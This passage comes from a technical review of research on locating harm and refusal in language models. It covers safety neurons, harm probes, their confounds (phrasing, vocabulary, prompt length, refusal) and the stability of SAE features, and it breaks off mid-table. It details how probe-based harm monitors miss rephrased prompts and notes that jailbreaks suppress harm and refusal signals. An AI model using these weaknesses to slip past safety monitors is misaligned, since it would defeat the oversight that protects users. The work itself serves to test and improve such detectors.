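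Li and colleagues then built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns inside the model than on the content of the queries. The "every query" rule offers a simpler explanation, since a list of mostly general-purpose neurons would change little with the topic, and much of the remaining variation would be due to chance.

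The correlations for SNIP and Wanda are also uncertain. They come from only ten pairs, formed from five types of harm. Each type appears in four pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The p-values are calculated as if they were, so they may be too low.

### What counts as the same neuron in another layer?

A residual-stream coordinate carries over from one layer to the next because each layer only adds to its value. If each layer's update is independent of the sum so far and has a tenth of the coordinate's starting variance, the coordinate's values before and after the first layer correlate at 1/√1.1, or 0.95. After five layers, the correlation with the starting value is still 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

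If SIREN's units are layer outputs, that alone should often lead its probes to select the same coordinates in neighboring layers. Such agreement would be weak evidence that these coordinates have a special role in representing harm. A fair test would compare this agreement with how strongly unselected coordinates correlate between the same layers.

The numbering of feed-forward neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons' rows of W₁, entries of b₁ and columns of W₂ leaves the block's output unchanged. Neuron 812 in layer 10 therefore has no particular relation to neuron 812 in layer 11. Comparing the lists from two layers by neuron number would give roughly chance overlap even if both layers represented harm in the same way.

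Researchers could match neurons across layers by their activations, or by their columns of W₂, which are comparable because every layer writes into the same residual stream. Behrouzi and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also treat the two expansions in each block as separate sets of neurons, although the model multiplies each entry of one by the same-numbered entry of the other. They could check whether the probes for the two expansions tend to select neurons with the same numbers.

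### Do methods agree on which layers matter?

It is easier to compare which layers stand out. SafeLayer, which Shen Li and others proposed in 2025, first compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of queries to find the layer where those for a harmful and an ordinary query start to become less similar than those for two ordinary queries. It then tries to find the exact block of safety layers by scaling the weights in a range of layers up or down and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses.

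Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage. In all four models they tested, the gap opened in about the same middle layers with each of ten harmful datasets. They could not reproduce the second stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, and their counts did not match the published ones. When they replaced the questions with two samples from another benchmark, the curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat had several peaks, but the method uses a single peak to mark the end of the block.

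The layers where harmful and ordinary queries begin to separate are fairly stable, but the boundary of the layers that control refusal depends on the questions. These are also different properties, because the first stage concerns detection and the second is a causal test.

Other methods identify other layers. SIREN's probes were most accurate in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. Zhao and colleagues found that safety almost collapsed when they switched off the safety neurons in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, or in the first 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they worked backwards from the last layer, it collapsed only after they had switched off nearly all of them. These results are compatible, because later layers can depend on earlier ones to produce the signal that a probe detects.

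The best layers can also change with the data. Blicharz and Grunwald found 30% to 36% of the stable coordinates in BERT's last layer for text from generators trained to follow instructions, compared with 4% and 13% for the two generators without such training.

### Lists from layers where the probe fails

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested how well each layer separates harmful statements from safe ones in 16 models. Their pairs include "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement and train a linear probe without harm labels, using the loss

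(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

where p_yes and p_no are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term pushes the outputs to add up to one, and the second pushes one of them towards zero.

Many layers separated the statements poorly. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy was at least 75% in 28% of layers and above 62.5% in 52.4% of them. In smaller models, the figures were 1.6% and 19%. A probe trained on harm labels would probably do better, so these figures may understate how many layers contain information about harm. The probe might also detect whether a statement is true, which this type of probe was designed to do.

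Sadiekh and colleagues compared whole layers rather than lists of neurons, but their results point to a weakness in NeST's selection rule. The rule standardizes weights within each layer, so it selects neurons whose weights stand out from the rest of their layer, regardless of how well that layer's probe predicts harm. If the weights were normally distributed, a layer whose probe did no better than chance would contribute as many neurons as the layer with the best probe. The neurons selected from the chance-level layer could even recur across datasets if the probes started from the same weights.

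Reporting each layer's overlap next to its probe's accuracy on new prompts would show whether this happens. Behrouzi and colleagues computed overlaps by layer but published only one figure per model, and they never changed the benign prompts. No one appears to have published a test that varies the seed, the harmful prompts and the benign prompts, separately and together, for either NeST or an L1 harmfulness probe. By running each combination several times, researchers could estimate how much each of the three affects which neurons are selected, and identify the neurons that are selected regardless.

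## Do the chosen neurons respond to harm or to something that accompanies it?

A neuron that every run selects may still respond to something other than harm. Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so the two groups also differ in topic, vocabulary, phrasing and length. Any such difference that predicts the label is a confound, because a probe can use it instead of harm. Repeating the selection on new samples from the same datasets can't reveal a confound, since every sample contains it.

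### How a confound gets onto the list

Suppose that 95% of the harmful prompts in a training set are questions and 95% of the harmless ones are commands. One neuron fires on every question and on nothing else. Another responds to harm, firing on 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. The question neuron's correlation with the label is 0.90, and the harm neuron's is 0.60. If the two neurons are independent given the label, they correlate at 0.54 with each other, and a lasso with λ = 0.1 gives the question neuron a weight of 0.75 and the harm neuron a weight of 0.10.

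The question neuron then has 89% of the total weight, so SIREN's rule with η = 0.6 would select only that neuron. This selection would also be very stable. With 500 prompts, the harm neuron's correlation with the label has a standard error of about 0.04, and the correlation would have to rise by more than 0.2 for the rule to select the harm neuron too. The probe would classify about 95% of new prompts from the same datasets correctly, but it would miss every harmful command.

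Prompt length can also mislead a probe, especially one that uses each neuron's highest activation in a prompt, as NeST does. Suppose harmful prompts have 100 tokens, harmless ones have 20, and a neuron's activations are random noise, independent from token to token. If we compare one prompt of each kind, the highest of the 120 values is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the harmful prompt with probability 100/120. The neuron would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.83 without responding to anything in the text. Averaging over tokens, as SIREN does, avoids this problem.

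### Do harm probes rely on such cues?

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that read the residual stream at the last token of a prompt. The probes were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and used every coordinate instead of a sparse selection. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on the same data, and usually above 95%. Words and short phrases are therefore nearly enough to detect harm in these datasets.

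The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from datasets they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven models, the probes detected 0% to 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 15.2% of those in AdvBench. When the harmful training prompts came from BeaverTailsEval instead, the probes detected 10.5% to 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts and 12.1% to 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts.

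Random guessing would catch half, so the probes had learned something that misled them on the new data. Grammar is one possible explanation, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while AdvBench and much of Alpaca consist of commands. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly, another harmless dataset, also contains many questions, and the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of its prompts.

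To test the effect of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. Both sets are harmless, so a good detector should flag none of them.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts called malicious | Paraphrased prompts called malicious |
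|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it, AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it, HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes respond to phrasing. They also respond to individual words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions that contained alarming words.

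Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the probes mainly learn surface patterns instead of harm. The table can't establish that, because it reports accuracy at a fixed cutoff. Suppose a probe gave every cleaned prompt a score of 0.7 and every harmful original a score of 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 would classify all the cleaned prompts as malicious, even though the probe ranked every harmful prompt above them. The cleaning may also have left traces of the original, because GPT-4o was instructed to use words that look or sound similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A useful further test would be to paraphrase the harmful prompts and count how many the probes still detect.

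Changing the layer or the classifier made little difference. Even in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test a sparse probe, but an L1 penalty would not remove a confound, because it tends to keep the units that best predict the label.

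Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and for nearly all of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that probes fail to use that understanding. The models had no training set from which to learn the quirks of these datasets, which supports that reading. But there are no results for the models' answers on the cleaned prompts, which would have been a harder test.

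### Can an untrained network detect harm?

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so probing one shows how well surface cues alone can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Maruyama and Pace studied the open model Olmo 3 7B at 39 points in its training, including the very start. At each point, they subtracted the average residual-stream activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. This probe isn't sparse, because it uses every coordinate. The harmful prompts covered seven types of harm from the BeaverTails dataset, with 1,000 training prompts for each, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca.

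Near initialization, the AUROC was already about 0.9. This is possible because even an untrained model gives each token its own random vector. In the simplest case, a prompt's activation is the average of its token vectors, and the direction is

sum over all tokens t of (share of t in harmful text − share of t in harmless text) × vector of t

Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to each other, so each token that is more common in the harmful training prompts raises a prompt's score along this direction, and each token that is more common in the harmless ones lowers it. In effect, the probe classifies prompts by their word counts, much like naive Bayes.

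Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts. Near the start of training, this lowered the AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed close to its maximum, so some other cue must have remained after the rewording.

The untrained model scored near chance at distinguishing harmful prompts from Wang and colleagues' cleaned versions (about 0.5 to 0.7 AUROC, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace). The AUROC then generally rose during training. Because AUROC measures ranking without a cutoff, this rise is evidence that trained models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary and sentence structure. When the harmless prompts were the paraphrased ones, early scores were high again because paraphrasing had introduced a new structural difference between the two groups.

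Directions from the earliest checkpoints also failed to control refusal reliably when Maruyama and Pace added them to the finished model's activations. This is weaker evidence, because training changes the model's representations, so even a meaningful early direction might not work later.

Probes for other concepts have the same problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. Their title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative. For safety neurons, a researcher could repeat the whole selection on a copy of the model with random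 weights. If a few of its neurons detected harm almost as well, the original probe's accuracy would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

### Random labels as a control

Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for properties of words, such as part of speech. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorizing which word goes with which label. They define

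selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representation.

This doesn't transfer directly to harmfulness, which is a property of whole prompts. If each prompt got its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new prompts, however much it could memorize. A closer equivalent would be to assign a random label to each opening word, such as "how" or "write", and give that label to every prompt that starts with the word.

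Training a probe on random labels for individual prompts can still show how easily it fits its training data. With more neurons than prompts, an unpenalized linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly. With twice as many prompts as adjustable weights, it can still fit about half of all possible labelings. Each NeST probe for Llama-3.2-1B takes 8,192 neurons as input, so it could probably fit random labels on 8,000 prompts perfectly. A SIREN probe with about 2,048 units could not fit random labels perfectly on 189,000 examples.

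To get a baseline for selection, a researcher could shuffle the harmfulness labels 100 times, run the selection each time, and count how often each neuron is chosen. If a neuron is often chosen with shuffled labels, its selection with the real labels may be due to something like the scale of its activations.

Neither kind of random label can reveal a confound. A probe that detected questions instead of harm would do badly on random labels and well on the real ones, so it would still have high selectivity.

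### Harm or refusal?

Some confounds arise inside the model, so better-matched wording can't remove them. The most important is probably refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by adding vectors to models' activations. Adding a harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they interpreted the instruction as harmful. They also found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

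*HARC (2026)* likewise describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and finds that jailbreaks suppress them before the model starts its reply. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers still often use the refusal direction to predict harmfulness.

Suppose a probe is trained on 500 harmful prompts, of which the model refuses 475, and 500 harmless ones, of which it refuses 25. A neuron that fires exactly when the model is about to refuse predicts the harmfulness label correctly for 950 of the 1,000 prompts. A neuron that responds to harm but predicts only 900 correctly would rank below it. A refusal neuron would then top the list of "harmfulness neurons", probably on every resample.

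The 50 prompts on which refusal and harm disagree can distinguish the two neurons. The refusal neuron misclassifies all of them, while the harm neuron would classify roughly 45 correctly. If the probe were trained on equal numbers of refused and answered prompts within each class, the refusal neuron's accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance. This requires many harmful requests that the model answers. Successful jailbreaks are an obvious source, but their elaborate wording would introduce a new confound unless the harmless prompts used it too.

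SIREN combines prompts and replies under one label, so the same neuron can count towards both "harmful" and "harmless". A refusal neuron that fires on harmful prompts may also fire when the model reads a reply that refuses, and such replies are labelled harmless. Its weight, and perhaps its place on the list, would then depend on the mix of prompts and replies in the training data.

However, probes can be highly accurate without relying on refusal. Wang and colleagues also probed the base versions of three models, before safety training, and accuracy on familiar datasets was at least 99.2%. Vocabulary and phrasing alone could explain that result.

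### How one neuron can have several meanings

Even with perfectly matched prompts, a neuron that distinguishes harmful from harmless ones may also respond to other concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons that represent concepts in pairs. In a version adapted to harm, neurons 1 and 2 fire together for bombs, neurons 1 and 3 for chairs, and neurons 2 and 3 for bread. Each neuron is polysemantic because it fires for two concepts, so identifying a single concept requires a pair.

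A model could represent each concept with a pair of neurons, and 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use overlapping patterns like these to represent more concepts than they have neurons. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose bombs, chairs and bread each activate a different pair of the same three neurons. A text about bombs and chairs then activates all three, so it also appears to be about bread.

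If a probe can use only one neuron to detect bombs, the neuron selected depends on the harmless examples. Neuron 2 separates the classes perfectly if those examples are all about chairs, and neuron 1 does if they are all about bread. Either selection would be stable across seeds and samples, although neither neuron encodes "bomb".

### Do most neurons mix unrelated concepts?

For several years, many interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons respond to more than one feature. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features of the computation. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its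 most generous measure.

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) but argues that the older view is wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

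Cammarata's working hypothesis is that many neurons that look polysemantic have spread from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, and that most have one dominant role, though some are polysemantic. A probe that averages neuron activations over a prompt therefore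 includes many weak activations, which affect the model least and are hardest to interpret.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

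That finding does not rule out the kind of polysemanticity that affects probes, in which a neuron fires in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. Its output has a consistent meaning, but a probe reads only the activation. The probe could therefore select this neuron as a sign of harm if the harmful set contained enough hacking requests and the harmless set contained no religious text.

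Other researchers question how far the new results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both numbers are far larger than a list of a few hundred safety neurons. But these counts measure only sparsity, and a model could use many neurons that each have one clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% claim.

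Other work also supports sparsity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed relatively few feed-forward neurons to trace the parts of a model that produce a given behavior.

### Which safety neurons do these results cover?

The results from Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap concern hidden units of feed-forward blocks, but SIREN almost certainly selects residual-stream coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B. The residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so there is less reason to expect individual coordinates to have clear meanings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in feed-forward neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the residual stream.

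NeST only partly fits Shone and Dunlap's definition of a neuron's activation as the number that multiplies its output vector. That number combines both expansions, but NeST probes each one separately. It can therefore select an entry that is large on harmful prompts even when the matching entry in the other expansion is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. The hallucination neurons in the audit by Cavus and colleagues fit the definition better, because their scores measure what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

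### How well can a single neuron detect harm?

A neuron can respond to one specific thing other than harm. The label "harmful" covers many different things, and Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for different types of harm never merged into one during training. The directions for violence, drugs and financial crime stayed fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed apart. Much of this pattern was present before training, so vocabulary may explain part of it. Still, the pattern suggests that a harmfulness probe may combine neurons for weapons, fraud and insults instead of finding neurons for harm in general.

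Some direct evidence on single neurons comes from work on toxicity, a narrower concept that mostly concerns rude and abusive language. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues compared detectors based on single neurons with detectors that read a whole layer. On Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, the average AUROC across four models was 54.7% for neurons and 63.3% for layers, where 50% is chance. On ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset, the averages were 56.9% and 61.0%. Both kinds of detector are weak. Shaik and colleagues report the improvement on Jigsaw as 15.84 percentage points, but that is the relative gain, and the difference is 8.66 points.

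The comparison may also understate how well the layer detectors perform. For all eight models, the layer detector's AUROC equals its recall to two decimal places, as expected if Shaik and colleagues calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions and averaged recall over the two classes. Using yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores usually lowers AUROC. The figures for single neurons don't match in this way, so they probably come from continuous activations.

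A sparse probe could detect harm well even if none of its neurons did so alone. For example, combining about 120 neurons that each have an AUROC of 54.7% would give an AUROC of 90% if their activations were independent given the label and normally distributed with the same variance in both classes. Real neurons are correlated, so more would be needed, but SIREN selects hundreds across a model's layers. Such a probe would support the claim that the set detects harm, but give little reason to say that any particular neuron encodes it.

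Choosing neurons without labels also prevents confounds in a labeled training set from affecting the selection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by examining the texts that activate them, automated descriptions of them, and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If confounds explain part of the classifiers' lead, that lead should shrink on harmful prompts paired with cleaned versions of the same prompts.

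## Are sparse autoencoder features or whole directions more stable?

Researchers can also describe harm using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or whole directions instead of neurons. An SAE replaces the neurons with a larger set of learned features, each meant to represent one concept. A harmfulness direction uses every coordinate of the activations at once. SAE features have a source of instability that neurons don't. Directions seem more stable, as long as researchers read the activations in the same way, but they show less about where a model represents harm.

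### How an SAE learns its features

Researchers train an SAE on activations from a frozen model, without any harm labels. Given an activation vector x, the SAE's encoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and its decoder tries to rebuild x from the result:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f is longer than x, often many times longer, and each of its entries is the activation of one feature. Each feature also has a column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The SAE therefore rewrites x as a weighted sum of directions. Training minimizes

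(squared length of x − x̂) + λ S(f)

where S(f) is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, such as the sum of their absolute activations. This L1 penalty applies to activations, whereas the one in a sparse probe applies to weights. TopK SAEs do without the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

Superposition is the reason to hope that features match concepts better than neurons do. In the earlier three-neuron example, no single neuron means "bomb", but an SAE could give bombs their own feature, with direction (1, 1, 0). This works only if the concepts sometimes occur apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. An SAE trained only on chats in which the model refuses every harmful request might therefore merge harm and refusal into one feature.

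A list of SAE features can change because a newly trained SAE contains different features, or because a probe selects different features from the same SAE. A list of neurons can change only because a probe selects different ones, since the model fixes which neurons exist.

### Do two SAEs learn the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, and both similarities were at least 0.7. Random vectors with hundreds of entries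 almost never reach that similarity.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features (a Jaccard overlap of 0.27). Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18). Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

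The seed matters because an SAE's training objective, unlike an L1 probe's, is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. A single SAE misses some interpretable features that one trained with another seed would find. For example, one feature that appeared with only one seed fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automated explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1.

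A shared seed can also make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. They later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match. The NeST comparison between datasets may have the same problem.

### Can better training fix this?

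Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They match features in much the same way but report the average cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M.

This figure isn't directly comparable to the 42%, because the two measure different things. In Song and colleagues' study, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Combined with the average of 0.80, this implies that between 46% and 83% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their SAEs were half as wide. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs.

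The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues got their best results with TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even when they controlled for sparsity. The answer may depend on the model and on how carefully each type was tuned.

In Song and colleagues' data, common features are more stable than rare ones. Features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose report a less consistent pattern, in which many unshared features fire often. If rare features are less stable, a feature for a specific danger, such as nerve agents, would be among the least reproducible, because such dangers seldom appear in ordinary training text.

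Song and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true features. When the SAE had 160 features to represent 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra features gave the SAE several good ways to represent the same true feature. An L1 probe can similarly select either neuron 812 or neuron 2077.

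### The most stable features resemble neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a much lower figure for Gemma 3 4B, the model used in the hallucination audit. It compares two SAEs with 262,144 features each, trained with different seeds on the output of the same feed-forward block. 4.81% of the features in one SAE had a close match in the other.

Most of the features that recurred were neuron-like. In this study, a feature is neuron-like if its encoder and decoder vectors both have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the output vector of the same neuron.

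| Type of feature | Share of all features | Share that recur with a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-like | 4.39% | 83.4% |
| Other | 95.61% | 1.20% |

Neuron-like features make up 76.1% of the features that recur. There are about 11,500 of them in a layer with 10,240 neurons, so some neurons must correspond to more than one feature. At least in this layer, the SAE's reproducible features mostly correspond to units that the model already had.

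These SAEs were eight times as wide as the ones Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia, and wider SAEs overlap less, so 4.81% isn't typical of all SAEs. It still weakens the case for switching from neurons to SAE features for stability. If a harm probe selected 20 typical features from one of these SAEs, about one would have a close match in the other. But a probe doesn't select typical features, and the ones it selects could be more stable than average.

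Arora and colleagues argue that new methods of this kind should include a comparison with feed-forward neurons, because nobody knows how much SAEs add. As of early December 2026, no such comparison appears to have been published for harmfulness or refusal.

### Do probes on SAE features detect concepts better?

There is much more evidence on how accurate SAE probes are than on whether they select the same features when refitted. The overlap of 0.86 in *CircuitSteer* measures how stable the selection of features is, but not how stable the features are when the SAE is retrained.

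In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained an L1 probe on them. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, improved results when the method with the best validation score was chosen for each task. SAE probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

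SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A feature for weapons could fail in the same way.

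The choice of baseline strongly affects such results. Taking each feature's highest activation in a prompt raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also combine information from several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and others in which SAE probes won on safety-relevant datasets, but that study compared them only with probes that read a single token. Kantamneni and Engels had argued in an earlier post that probing might be a good use for SAEs, but they later called their results "substantially more negative".

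### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, regardless of how the model answered. The training set combined harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into innocent tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

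A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 in distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit the training set and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse out of distribution. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the problem comes from the SAE rather than from how features are selected. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, without selecting features. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The original SAEs therefore lose some information about harm that matters mainly when prompts differ from the probe's training data.

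Sparse probes had similar accuracy whether their features were selected by mean difference or with an L1 penalty. The two methods did not necessarily select the same features, and Smith and colleagues report no overlap between them.

The near-perfect linear probe seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probes missed most harmful prompts from new datasets. Two differences probably explain much of this conflict. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts with alarming content, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on vocabulary or phrasing. They also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a classification cutoff, while Wang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed cutoff.

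SAEs also helped to prepare the data. One of the features that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only Alpaca contained questions. They cleaned up this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that researchers can often spot such problems without an SAE by looking at the text that most strongly activates an ordinary probe.

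### Is this a fair test of SAEs?

In a reply to the DeepMind report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that sparse probing tests the wrong thing. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield better classifiers, because a classifier that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one that uses many. Marks would prefer a test in which people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use.

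Neel Nanda, a co-author of the report, answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so there is less practical reason to use a method that fails at it. Nanda also thought that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts, either because the SAE is poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

Another commenter imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", which closely tracks the human label without matching it exactly. A good SAE would find the model's concept, so it would score worse on human labels than a linear probe, which would learn the human concept from those labels. This objection matters for localization because an explanation of the model should use the model's own concepts. To test it, the commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses, instead of human labels.

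None of these replies shows that SAE features are stable. A feature that belongs to the model should reappear when someone retrains the SAE, and most features in the wide SAEs did not. Low accuracy in classifying prompts doesn't rule out using SAE features to change a model's behavior, as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) does.

### Why a direction can be stable when a list is not

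The simplest harmfulness direction is the difference between two averages:

w = (average harmful activation − average harmless activation) / length of that difference

A prompt's score is x·w, where x is its activation vector and w is the direction. Each coordinate of w depends only on that coordinate's average activations, so a small change in the data produces a small change in w. Under an L1 penalty, a neuron's weight also depends on the weights given to similar neurons.

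A list of the largest coordinates can still change. Suppose a researcher measures how much higher three neurons' average activations are on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, in two samples:

| Neuron | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.92 | 1.01 |

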